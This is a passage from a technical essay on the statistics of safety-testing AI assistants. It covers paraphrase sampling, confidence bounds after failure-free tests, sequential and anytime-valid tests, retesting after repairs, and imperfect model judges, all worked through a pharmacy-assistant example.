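| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.07% | 10.83% (remainder) |
| Repeated outputs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

With differences between models left out, the intraclass correlation averages about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. At a cost ratio of 20, the best k would be about two for originality and seven for the number of ideas, even though both scores come from the same outputs. But several of the ten prompts were not paraphrases. In one, the model was told that it was the most creative person on the planet, which changes the request. The minor rewordings scored about the same as the original, so ρ for true paraphrases would be lower than 0.82.

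None of these shares can be carried over to a pharmacy assistant. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything that could matter. The tester then estimates the size of each source of variation and projects the error of every design the budget allows. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings of their instructions instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a plan that spent two-thirds of its calls on repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out.

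### Estimating ρ from the test itself

Suppose the test with 100 paraphrases and 30 outputs each finds 30 failures, all on one paraphrase. The estimated failure rate is 1%. If the tester treats the 3,000 outputs as independent, the ordinary formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.3%.

A *clustered standard error* takes the grouping into account. The tester averages the results for each paraphrase and uses the spread of those m averages, p̂ᵢ:

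SE² = Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (m(m − 1))

This raises the upper bound to 2.6%. Clustered errors were standard in survey research and economics long before Evan Miller recommended them for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). They rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when all the failures come from one paraphrase.

An exact alternative is to count the paraphrases that produce at least one failure in k outputs. A paraphrase's chance of doing so is never lower than its q(x), so a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of such paraphrases is also an upper bound on p. If one of 100 sampled paraphrases produces a failure, the bound is 4.7%. The bound is loose when failures are spread across many paraphrases, because a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs on every wording will show a failure on about 3% of paraphrases when k is 30.

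The tester can get a tighter answer by assuming a shape for the distribution of q(x). In a *beta-binomial model*, the per-paraphrase failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Fitting the model to the counts gives estimates of both p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, to fit such a model to results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task and model setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. The beta-binomial model fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model that did not estimate a separate success probability for each task. This pattern implies a high intraclass correlation when attempts are grouped by task, but the correlation need not be high when outputs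 are grouped by the wording of a single task.

A *generalized linear mixed model* does a similar job by adding a random effect for each paraphrase to the log-odds of failure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested this approach for NIST, the US standards institute, on 22 models and three benchmarks, and got more precise estimates than with simple averages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, gives an example that resembles the spread and concentrated assistants. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. When the task was reading small tables, results tended to be consistent for each question and differed more between questions. When it was spotting invalid arguments, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

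### How many are enough?

Several papers offer rules for when to stop adding samples. These rules are useful for estimating a score but unreliable when failures are rare.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many versions of a prompt a tester needs. The method runs a reference model, preferably a cheap one, on many versions (100 in the experiments) and finds the smallest number whose average score should fall within one percentage point of the average over all 100 at least 90% of the time. That number depended on both the model and the benchmark. Among five models on MMLU, the variance of the score across versions was close to zero for some and 0.0031 for another. By the normal approximation, a tester would need about six versions if the variance is 0.0002 and about 84 if it is 0.0031.

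One percentage point is ten times the pharmacy's threshold, so the margin would have to be much smaller. Even with a smaller margin, the recipe returns an answer of one if the reference model passes on all 100 versions, because every subset then has the same average.

Rules for choosing k are also unreliable when no failures are observed. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses Miller's rule of repeating each item until the noise left after averaging is much smaller than the variance between items, which here means that (1 − ρ)/k should be much smaller than ρ. This shows when further repeats stop helping, but it ignores how much of the budget a new item uses. With no failures, both variances are estimated as zero, so the rule gives no guidance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports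 that estimates for a single prompt stabilize after about 20 to 50 outputs. But a paraphrase that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing 50 clean outputs, in which case its estimated failure rate stays at zero and looks stable even though it is wrong.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three outputs per prompt. In its test, Llama 3.1 8B answered each harmful request under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A single answer matched the majority verdict of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and a majority of three matched it on 95%. The majority verdict is the wrong target for the pharmacy, because it would count a paraphrase as safe even if it produced the dangerous answer 30% of the time.

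### When nothing fails

If all 3,000 outputs pass, the estimate of ρ is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The clustered standard error is zero, and a mixed model can return a useful value only if that value comes from its prior.

The tester can still bound p without assuming anything about q(x). A paraphrase gets through k outputs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, which is at most 1 − q. Averaged over the distribution of paraphrases, that probability is at most 1 − p. For m independently drawn paraphrases, the chance of a clean test is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to α gives the upper bound

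p_U = 1 − α^(1/m)

The number of outputs per paraphrase has dropped out. With 100 paraphrases the bound is 2.95%, whereas 3,000 independent trials would give 0.1%.

No formula can improve on 2.95% without further assumptions, because an assistant that always fails on 2.9% of paraphrases and never on the rest has a 5.3% chance of a clean test, however many outputs the tester samples per paraphrase. An assistant that fails at the pharmacy's threshold rate of 0.1% passes about 5% of the time, as intended, if its failures are evenly spread across paraphrases, but 90% of the time if they are all on one paraphrase in 1,000.

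A tester might use the ρ measured on an earlier version of the assistant that did fail. If ρ is known to be 0.3, failures are hardest to catch when they are concentrated in a few paraphrases that each fail about 30% of the time. Thirty outputs from any such paraphrase in the sample will almost certainly include a failure. A test with no failures then shows that fewer than about 2.95% of paraphrases are of this kind, which puts p below about 0.9%. Also assuming that failure rates follow a Beta distribution halves this bound to about 0.45%.

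The borrowed value is likely too low, because a developer who repaired the earlier version probably found the widespread failures first, and those that remain may be concentrated on fewer wordings. Even so, none of these assumptions brings the bound down to the pharmacy's threshold of 0.1%. To pass without assumptions about q(x), the test needs 2,995 independently drawn paraphrases, and one output for each is enough.

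### What repetition does buy

Repeated outputs help with a different claim, that few paraphrases have a high failure probability. Let s be the share of paraphrases with q(x) above τ. Each of these has a chance of at most (1 − τ)ᵏ of getting through k outputs cleanly, so the chance of a clean test is at most [1 − s(1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ)]ᵐ. Setting this equal to α gives

s_U = (1 − α^(1/m)) / (1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ)

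If the pharmacy tests 100 paraphrases with 30 outputs each and every output is clean, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.1% of paraphrases fail more than 10% of the time (τ = 10%). With only one output for each paraphrase, that bound would have been 29.5%. With 30 outputs each but τ = 1%, it is 11.3%.

The tester doesn't have to choose τ in advance if the plan allows a claim only after a clean test. A system that violates the bound at even one τ has less than a 5% chance of a clean test, so all the bounds hold simultaneously at 95% confidence.

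Still, repetition is only a substitute for paraphrases that the tester can't afford. If the pharmacy spread its 3,000 outputs over 3,000 fresh paraphrases and all of them passed, the share failing more than one time in ten would be below 1.0%, and p would be below 0.1%. The trade-off matters when paraphrases are expensive. These designs all cost about as much as 5,000 outputs, with a paraphrase again priced at 20 outputs:

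| Outputs per paraphrase | Paraphrases | Independent outputs they are worth at ρ = 0.3 | Bound on p after a clean test, no assumptions | Bound on the share failing more than 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 238 | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 217 | 407 | 1.37% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 185 | 463 | 1.61% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 142 | 410 | 2.09% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 100 | 309 | 2.95% | 3.1% |

Sampling about seven outputs per paraphrase is best for estimating p, about 15 for bounding the share of bad paraphrases, and one for an assumption-free bound on p. Sampling 30 is never best. Seven is a reasonable compromise if the pharmacy wants to make more than one of these claims.

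### A fixed bank of paraphrases

In this test, 3,000 clean outputs from 100 paraphrases justify a bound of 0.1% only when the claim is limited to those 100 paraphrases. The choice of wording is then no longer random. If the tester samples equally from each paraphrase, the chance of a clean test is at most (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, where p is now the average failure rate across the 100 paraphrases.

This suits the version of the product in which patients choose from 40 fixed questions. The pharmacy could sample 75 outputs for each question. If it wants a bound on the rate patients experience, it could instead divide the 3,000 outputs in proportion to how often patients choose each question. When patients type their own questions, the same calculation is still correct for the 40 fixed wordings, but most patients will never use those wordings.

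Keller and colleagues draw this distinction for benchmarks. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes chance variation in which questions were chosen for the benchmark.

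Many published error bars cover only the narrower claim. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. They separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

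More data can make a confidence interval less reliable when all of it comes from one setup. In an experiment on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, Messing replaced the voters with a single judge model and one set of instructions. The nominal 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all the judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed it around the result for that one setup.

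A fixed setup is also easier to exploit. Messing calculated that a developer who enters 27 versions of a model and reports only the best would gain 56 points on the Arena's rating scale by luck, if one judge with one set of instructions did the scoring. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduced the gain to 32 points.

### Batches of paraphrases and families of intents

The formulas assume that the tester draws the m paraphrases independently, but asking a language model for a list breaks this assumption. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini for five unique paraphrases of each benchmark question in a single call. The model writes the fifth paraphrase with the first four in its context, so the fifth depends on them. If the first paraphrase has an anxious, chatty tone, the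 later ones may have it too, and if the assistant handles that tone badly, several paraphrases will fail together.

The call is the independent unit in such a design. If the pharmacy makes ten calls and gets ten paraphrases from each, the assumption-free bound after a clean test is 25.9%, compared with 2.95% for 100 separate draws. The 25.9% bound allows for the worst case, in which all the paraphrases from a call succeed or fail together. Less precision is lost if paraphrases from one call differ as much as paraphrases from different calls, but a clean test provides no way to check this. It is easier to request one paraphrase per call, each in a new conversation with random sampling switched on.

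Intents can form another level above paraphrases. Suppose the pharmacy sells 2,000 medicines with the same rule about missed doses, and tests 20 of them chosen at random, with 50 paraphrases for each and three outputs per paraphrase. With I intents, the variance of the average failure rate has three terms:

Var(p̂) = V_intent/I + V_paraphrase/(Im) + V_output/(Imk)

V_intent is the variance of the failure rate between medicines, V_paraphrase is the average variance between paraphrases of the same question, and V_output is the average variance between outputs for the same paraphrase. Testing more paraphrases per medicine does not reduce the V_intent term. If all 3,000 outputs pass, the assumption-free upper bound on the average failure rate over the 2,000 medicines is 13.9%, because the test includes only 20 independently drawn medicines. If the pharmacy sells only the medicines it tests, the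 V_intent term disappears, and the pharmacy can make a claim about each medicine separately.

The tester also has to decide how to weight the intents. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the two, which gives each subject equal weight. A pharmacy that wants to know how often its patients get a dangerous answer should instead weight each medicine by how often patients ask about it.

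## May the tester stop early, or repair the system and test again?

All the plans so far fix the number of trials before testing begins. A tester who has seen 1,500 clean results may want to stop, and a developer whose assistant has just failed will want another attempt. Without a statistical correction, further attempts can invalidate the guarantee.

A system exactly at the threshold passes a 5% test one time in 20. If the developer can repeat the test on fresh paraphrases up to five times and release the system at the first pass, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. With no limit on attempts, it is certain to pass eventually. The error comes from counting only the test that passed, even though each test is valid on its own.

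Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose a tester with a 1% threshold starts with the 299-trial clean test and, as long as the system doesn't pass, moves on to the plans that allow one, two and three failures. A system with p = 1% then has a 10.7% chance of passing at some stage, although each plan alone gives it at most 5%. Looking after every trial, with no end date, is worse still. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note, a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. (A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of results at least as far from it as those observed.)

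Stopping early to fail a system is always safe, because it cannot cause a false acceptance. In a clean test, the tester can stop at the first failure and skip the remaining trials. A system with p = 1% takes 100 trials on average to produce its first failure, compared with the 2,995 trials the pharmacy planned.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, devised in the 1940s, lets the tester stop early either to accept or to reject the system. The tester specifies two failure rates, the threshold p0 and a lower rate p1 that would be clearly acceptable. After each trial, the tester computes how many times more probable the results so far are at p1 than at p0. This ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is slightly more than 1, and a failure multiplies it by p1/p0.

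The system passes when the ratio reaches 1/α and fails when the ratio falls to β, the accepted chance of rejecting a system whose rate is p1. (Wald's own limits were slightly different.) With p0 = 1%, p1 = 0.1% and both error rates at 5%, the limits are 20 and 0.05. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.0091 and each failure divides it by ten. A run might go like this:

| Trials | Result | Ratio afterwards |
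|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | all pass | 6.11 |
| 201 | failure | 0.61 |
| 202 to 587 | all pass | 20.1, so the system passes |

Without the failure, the system would have passed at trial 332. Two failures within the first 179 trials would have ended the test with a rejection.

An assistant with p = 0.1% passes this test at least 95% of the time, after a little over 400 trials on average. The fixed plan that gives it a similar chance of passing, 97%, takes 628 trials if the tester completes it.

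### Bets that stay valid at any stopping time

Wald's ratio can also be read as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets before each trial that the output will pass, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly p0. In the run above, the gambler stakes 90% of their money on each trial. A pass increases their money by about 0.9%, and a failure loses the stake.

If the true failure rate is p0 or higher, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. The gambler's running total is an *e-process*, which means that if the hypothesis under test is true, the total's expected value is at most 1 when the gambler stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

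*Ville's inequality* guarantees that an e-process has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. To see why for α = 0.05, suppose the money reached $20 in more than 5% of runs. A gambler who always quit at $20 would then have more than $1 on average, which contradicts the definition. The guarantee covers the whole run, so the tester can check the results after every trial, stop when the budget runs out, or continue past the planned end.

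The same bets yield an *anytime-valid bound* on the failure rate. The tester imagines a separate gambler for each possible failure rate, betting at odds that would be fair if that rate were the true one. Once a gambler reaches $20, the tester rules out that gambler's rate and all higher ones. The bound can fall below the true rate only if the gambler for the true rate reaches $20, which happens in at most 5% of tests. With a 90% stake, the bound after n trials and c failures is roughly (3.3 + 2.6c)/n when the rates are small.

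The stake determines how much a failure costs. These are the numbers of trials needed to pass at p0 = 1% and 95% confidence:

| Failures | Fixed plan, chosen in advance | 50% staked | 90% staked | Everything staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 595 | 332 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 | 734 | 587 | never passes |
| 2 | 628 | 872 | 842 | never passes |
| 3 | 773 | 1,011 | 1,098 | never passes |

The sequential tester doesn't have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance, but the test is less efficient as a result. The best stake is 1 − p/p0, where p is the system's true failure rate and p0 is the threshold, so a tester who expects a failure rate one-tenth of the threshold should stake 90%. The tester may change the stake during the test, but must set each stake before seeing the next result.

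The tester may stop at any time but may not choose wordings based on earlier results. If an anxious message produces a failure and the tester responds by trying ten more anxious messages, those ten are not draws from the test distribution, and the test no longer bounds p. Zhou and colleagues study audits in which the auditor picks cases this way, and they point out that such audits cannot support a claim about average performance. They test two other hypotheses. The first is that every sufficiently common group of inputs meets a minimum score. Rejecting it shows that the system has a weak spot. The second is that the auditor's own search will find a weak spot. Rejecting it shows only that this search did not find one, unless the auditor's method would find any existing weak spot given enough time.

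Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. The pharmacy can't pass a system that early, because no valid test at its threshold and confidence level allows a pass before trial 2,995.

### ER-AUDIT

In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) stake everything on each trial. Their method, ER-AUDIT, checks whether fine-tuning has made a model worse on a question that the training did not target. The auditor has frozen copies of the model from before and after the training, and a question with two possible answers. For any wording of the question, the auditor can read the probability that each copy gives to the correct answer. The wording counts as degraded if this probability has fallen by more than a set amount, measured relative to the improvement on the task the training targeted.

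The audit has three steps:

1. The auditor asks a language model for a varied batch of paraphrases and tries them. A single degraded wording is a counterexample, and it ends the audit.
2. If the search finds no counterexample, the auditor draws fresh paraphrases. Each comes from a separate call with the same instructions.
3. After t fresh paraphrases without a counterexample, the auditor can claim with confidence 1 − η that a random paraphrase is non-degraded with probability at least η^(1/t).

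The paraphrases from the search can't count towards the bound, because the model wrote them as a batch.

The formula follows from the all-in bet. Suppose the probability of a non-degraded paraphrase is at most τ. At fair odds, each clean result multiplies the money by 1/τ, so t clean results multiply it by 1/τᵗ. This factor reaches 1/η when τ = η^(1/t). At 95% confidence, the lower bound is 74.1% after ten clean paraphrases, 94.2% after 50 and 97.0% after 100.

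This is the bound from the fixed clean test, stated for successes instead of failures, and it takes no more trials. Checking the results repeatedly usually requires more trials because each check gives a bad system another chance to pass. That doesn't happen in a clean test, since a run with a counterexample can never become clean again. The pharmacy can therefore monitor its clean test as it runs. A tester who stops after 1,500 clean trials can report an upper bound of 0.20% on the failure rate, which is a valid result but not a pass at 0.1%.

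The first counterexample permanently reduces ER-AUDIT's lower bound to zero, so one counterexample in 100 paraphrases gives the same bound as 100. A gambler who staked 90% instead of everything would still have a useful bound after one counterexample in 100, namely that at least 94.2% of paraphrases are non-degraded. This difference matters little to Wang and colleagues, because their audit is designed to find a counterexample. But the pharmacy tolerates a failure rate above zero, so staking everything would often reject an acceptable assistant, just as the fixed clean test does. The pharmacy must choose its stake before testing starts, because switching to a smaller one after a failure would be another retry.

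The two tests also bound different quantities. Wang and colleagues read the probability of the correct answer directly, so one evaluation shows whether a wording is degraded, and they bound the share of wordings that are degraded. The pharmacy sees only whether one sampled output failed, so the same formula bounds the average p.

Wang and colleagues built two benchmarks of paired questions, one targeted in training and one not. QuALITY-H has 222 pairs about long stories, and GPQA-H has 101 pairs about science. They compared two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, using up to 100 paraphrases per question in the search:

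| Benchmark | Questions | Counterexample found, first version | Counterexample found, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY-H | 222 | 90 | 103 |
| GPQA-H | 101 | 35 | 40 |

On QuALITY-H, the second version had higher accuracy on the untargeted questions but also more questions with a counterexample. Average accuracy can rise while the system does worse on particular questions under some wordings.

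The difference between the versions is less certain than the existence of counterexamples. If the two counts on QuALITY-H were independent, a gap of 13 would be only about 1.2 standard errors. The two versions answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more informative. Two other models showed the same ordering on both benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation. The counts also depend on the auditor's threshold for degradation. For gpt-oss-20b, the first version had the higher average bound at every threshold tested.

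For the final step, Wang and colleagues drew up to 100 fresh paraphrases from each of two language models. The lower of the two bounds holds for both sources without a stricter η, for the same reason that the pharmacy could test 50 medicines at the full 5% each. With 100 paraphrases per source, no question's bound could exceed 97.0% at 95% confidence.

### Repair and retest

Suppose the pharmacy draws 3,000 paraphrases and finds three dangerous answers. The developer should read them and fix whatever caused them. But testing the repaired assistant on the same 3,000 paraphrases gives almost no information about its failure rate.

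Suppose the assistant always fails on thousands of rare wordings that together make up 0.1% of the test distribution, and the repair fixes only the three that the test found. The failure rate is still almost exactly 0.1%, but all 3,000 old paraphrases now pass, so a tester who treated them as a new sample would certify the assistant. Dropping the three repaired wordings doesn't help, because the remaining 2,997 were selected for having passed.

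The next claim needs fresh paraphrases from the same test distribution. The three old failures are still worth rerunning before every release. If one fails again, the developer knows that an old fault has returned.

Fresh paraphrases make each test valid, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a bad system passes. A developer whose repairs never work has a 22.6% chance of getting a system at the threshold through at least one of five tests. One solution is to divide the permitted error among the attempts in advance, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and half the previous share to each later attempt. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. At the pharmacy's threshold, the first three tests then require 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 trials without a failure, and each later test requires about 693 more than the one before.

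A developer who expects to make several repairs can avoid most of this burden by using informal tests on separate paraphrases to guide the repairs, then running one official test at the full 5% with 2,995 fresh paraphrases. The developer can run as many informal tests as necessary, provided that the claim does not rely on their results.

### Choosing the best of several prompts

Developers also get repeated chances to pass when they write several system prompts (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) and keep the one that scores best. If 20 prompts each put the assistant exactly at the threshold, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 64%.

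The Bonferroni correction works here even when all candidates face the same paraphrases and tend to fail together. With 20 prompts, the pharmacy would test each at the 0.25% level, which takes 5,989 clean trials per prompt, twice as many as if it tested only one. It could instead choose a winner on one set of paraphrases and test only that prompt on 2,995 fresh ones. This requires less testing, but if the winner fails, the pharmacy has no other certified prompt to use.

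*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* split a total allowed error of 10% evenly across 20 prompts for a model that screens out attacks, so each prompt had to meet its target at an error level of 0.5%. No prompt qualified in four of 12 settings, even though the targets were loose, allowing the model to miss between 10% and 30% of attacks.

Dividing by 20 works because the 20 prompts exist before anyone looks at the test data. It doesn't cover a developer who reads the results, rewrites the prompt and scores it on the same data again. For that case, the researchers used a procedure called Guess-and-Check, which limits what the developer can learn from the protected data:

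1. It computes an upper bound for the new prompt on the training data. If that bound is already too high, the prompt is rejected without touching the protected data.
2. Otherwise, it computes a bound on the protected data. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the developer sees only the training bound.
3. If not, the developer gets a figure based on a rounded result from the protected data, and this uses up part of a limited budget.

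The confidence requirements tighten as the checks accumulate, and the search stops when the budget runs out. Using this procedure, the researchers found a qualifying prompt in all 12 settings, then repeated the search on 50 random divisions of one dataset. Every prompt that qualified, 49 at a target of 20% and 50 at a target of 30%, had a missed-attack rate below its target on separate test data. The average rates were 9% and 15%, well below the targets. All these targets are at least 100 times looser than the pharmacy's threshold of 0.1%, which would need far more protected data.

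### What a comparison with the old version can show

A failure rate belongs to a model together with its settings, so a test result no longer applies once the pharmacy changes the model, its settings, or anything else that shapes the answers, such as the system prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* adds that a change in the users or the attacks they attempt can also invalidate a certificate. Since models and prompts change often, the pharmacy may hope to compare each new version with the old one instead of repeating the whole test.

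The natural way to compare the two versions is to test both on the same paraphrases. Let b be the number of paraphrases on which the old version passes and the new one fails, and c the number on which the reverse happens. *McNemar's test*, from 1947, uses only the paraphrases on which the versions disagree. If the failure rate hasn't changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The tester concludes that the new version is worse if b is improbably large.

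Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of this test on 25,282 benchmark questions. Rerunning the identical model switched 1.3% of the marks between right and wrong, and changing the software or hardware switched up to 2.8%. None of these runs showed a significant decline in accuracy. Two compressed versions of the model switched 8.7% and 9.0% of the marks, but only the second was less accurate, by 0.79 percentage points. The direction of the changes is therefore a better measure of harm than their number.

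They also report detecting a decline of only 0.29 points in a larger model, but that finding is weaker. They ran three tests and flagged a model if any p-value was below 5%, a rule that can produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. The smallest p-value here was 2.5%, which becomes 7.5% after correcting for three tests.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions whose marks are unlikely to change. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, the marks for 5,604 never changed in ten slightly randomized runs. A trimmed set is good for detecting a decline, but a failure rate measured on it applies only to the unstable questions.

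Other tests check for any change in behaviour, whether or not quality declines. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample outputs before and after a change and use a second model to score how similar they are in meaning. They then shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. As they note, a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift using the chosen similarity score. "Take two tablets" and "do not take two tablets" might get a high similarity score, and a few dozen outputs would rarely include a one-in-a-thousand failure.

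With enough data, such tests have the opposite problem. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether "RA Fisher" was great, and then whether "R.A. Fisher", the same statistician, was. In 168,700 samples of each question, the model said yes 87.0% of the time without the full stops and 94.8% with them. The punctuation may not explain the whole gap, because in one place the paper ends the second question with "a great man". To avoid flagging such differences, the paper measures the rate of yes answers for a range of similar questions and reports a change only if the new rate is far from all of them. This method would be risky for the pharmacy. If one paraphrase already produced the dangerous answer 30% of the time, a new wording that did the same would count as normal.

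*An e-process can also monitor for change continuously.* *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends each new prompt to both versions of the model. A small neural network bets that their scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance, and the test raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α. The pharmacy could withdraw an update after an alarm. The guarantee only limits false alarms, so the test may miss a change if the network has not yet learned to bet well.

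None of these comparisons can replace the acceptance test. Suppose the old version passes all 3,000 paraphrases and the new one fails on three. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 12.5%, so the difference isn't statistically significant. Yet the new version's upper confidence bound is 0.26%, more than twice the threshold. A new version that is truly no worse than the old one can still be unacceptable, because the old one may never have met the threshold. For example, if each version fails on 30 of the 3,000 paraphrases, the comparison shows no decline, but both are far too dangerous to release.

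The pharmacy could try to combine the old version's pass with a limit on how much worse the new version can be. Suppose it somehow knew that the old failure rate was at most 0.05%. It would then have to show that the update adds less than 0.05 percentage points. That takes 5,990 paraphrases, with the new version passing every one that the old version passed, while testing the new version from scratch takes 2,995.

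## What if failures are mislabelled?

All the bounds so far assume that the judge labels every output correctly. A judge's *sensitivity*, Se, is the chance that it flags an output that really is a failure. Its *specificity*, Sp, is the chance that it passes an output that really is acceptable. (Some papers on model judges treat a correct answer as the "positive" result, which swaps the two terms.) The judge therefore flags outputs at the rate

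flag rate = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

The first term is the failures it catches, and the second is false alarms.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant fails 0.1% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The judge then flags about 1.1% of outputs, about eleven times the true failure rate. In 3,000 outputs, that means about 33 flags, of which about 30 are false alarms. If the pharmacy counted every flag as a failure, even a perfect assistant would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing the clean test.

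### Reading the flagged outputs

A pharmacist can read the 33 flagged answers and discard the false alarms, which is far less work than reading all 3,000. But the pharmacist never sees the failures that the judge passed. Confirmed failures occur at the rate Se · p, so the test bounds Se · p instead of p. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) pointed out in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that the usual bound for conventional software is also too optimistic if some failures go unnoticed.

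Reviewing only the answers the judge flagged can't reveal how many failures it misses. The pharmacist finds only failures the judge flagged, so the judge's sensitivity looks like 100%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test result is above some level, so they learn little about cancers in men with lower results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that confirming only the positive results overestimates sensitivity. Statistical corrections exist, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that they break down when there are few false negatives, as in the pharmacy's case.

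The pharmacist could also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If 300 of them contain no failure, that shows only that the failure rate among unflagged answers is below 1%, which is ten times the threshold. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 readings, and by then the judge has saved no work.

### Dividing by the sensitivity

The pharmacy can measure the judge's sensitivity separately by giving it outputs that are known to be failures. If the judge catches all K of them, the lower bound on its sensitivity is α^(1/K), at confidence 1 − α. For example, a judge that catches 59 out of 59 has a sensitivity of at least 95%, at 95% confidence.

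Dividing the upper bound on Se · p by the lower bound on Se gives an upper bound on p. After 2,995 trials with no confirmed failure, the result is 0.1% / 0.95, or 0.105%, which is slightly above the threshold. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined claim has only 90% confidence.

To restore 95% confidence, the pharmacy can split the permitted 5% error between the two bounds. An even split requires 3,926 clean trials. Giving 0.2% to the sensitivity bound and 4.8% to the bound from the trials requires 3,373, because the 59 known failures still support a sensitivity of 90% at 99.8% confidence.

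The extra trials are unnecessary if the assistant passes only when the judge catches all 59 known failures and the test has no confirmed failure. An assistant at the threshold has a 6.7% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a confirmed failure when the judge's sensitivity is 90%, compared with 5% when the judge is perfect. But a judge with 90% sensitivity has only a 0.2% chance of catching all 59 known failures. The chance of passing both parts is highest with a perfect judge, so it never exceeds 5%. This argument fails if the pharmacy tries one judge after another until one gets a perfect score.

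False alarms only add reading time, so it also makes sense to choose a judge that flags too many answers. A judge with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity would send the pharmacist only about 300 of the 3,000 answers.

### Where the known failures come from

All of this assumes that the 59 known failures are a random sample of the failures the assistant produces. At a failure rate of 0.1%, collecting 59 failures takes about 59,000 outputs, and a person would have to read every one. If the judge were used to find them instead, the sample would include only failures the judge can detect.

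Testers therefore get known failures from other sources. They might use an earlier version of the assistant or a weaker model, write dangerous answers by hand, or instruct a model to give the forbidden advice. The judge may find these failures easier or harder to recognize than the tested assistant's own failures.

Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of failure, and misses may cluster in one kind. Suppose the judge always catches blunt failures like "take two tablets tonight", but catches only 20% of subtle ones like "have the missed tablet with dinner, then tonight's at bedtime as usual". If all 59 known failures are blunt, the judge's measured sensitivity is 100%. If the assistant's real failures are all subtle, its actual sensitivity is 20%, and a bound of 0.1% should have been 0.5%. Repairs make this mismatch more likely, because developers fix the failures the judge catches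 and leave the ones it misses. Running the judge again on the same answers helps little if it mislabels that kind of answer every time.

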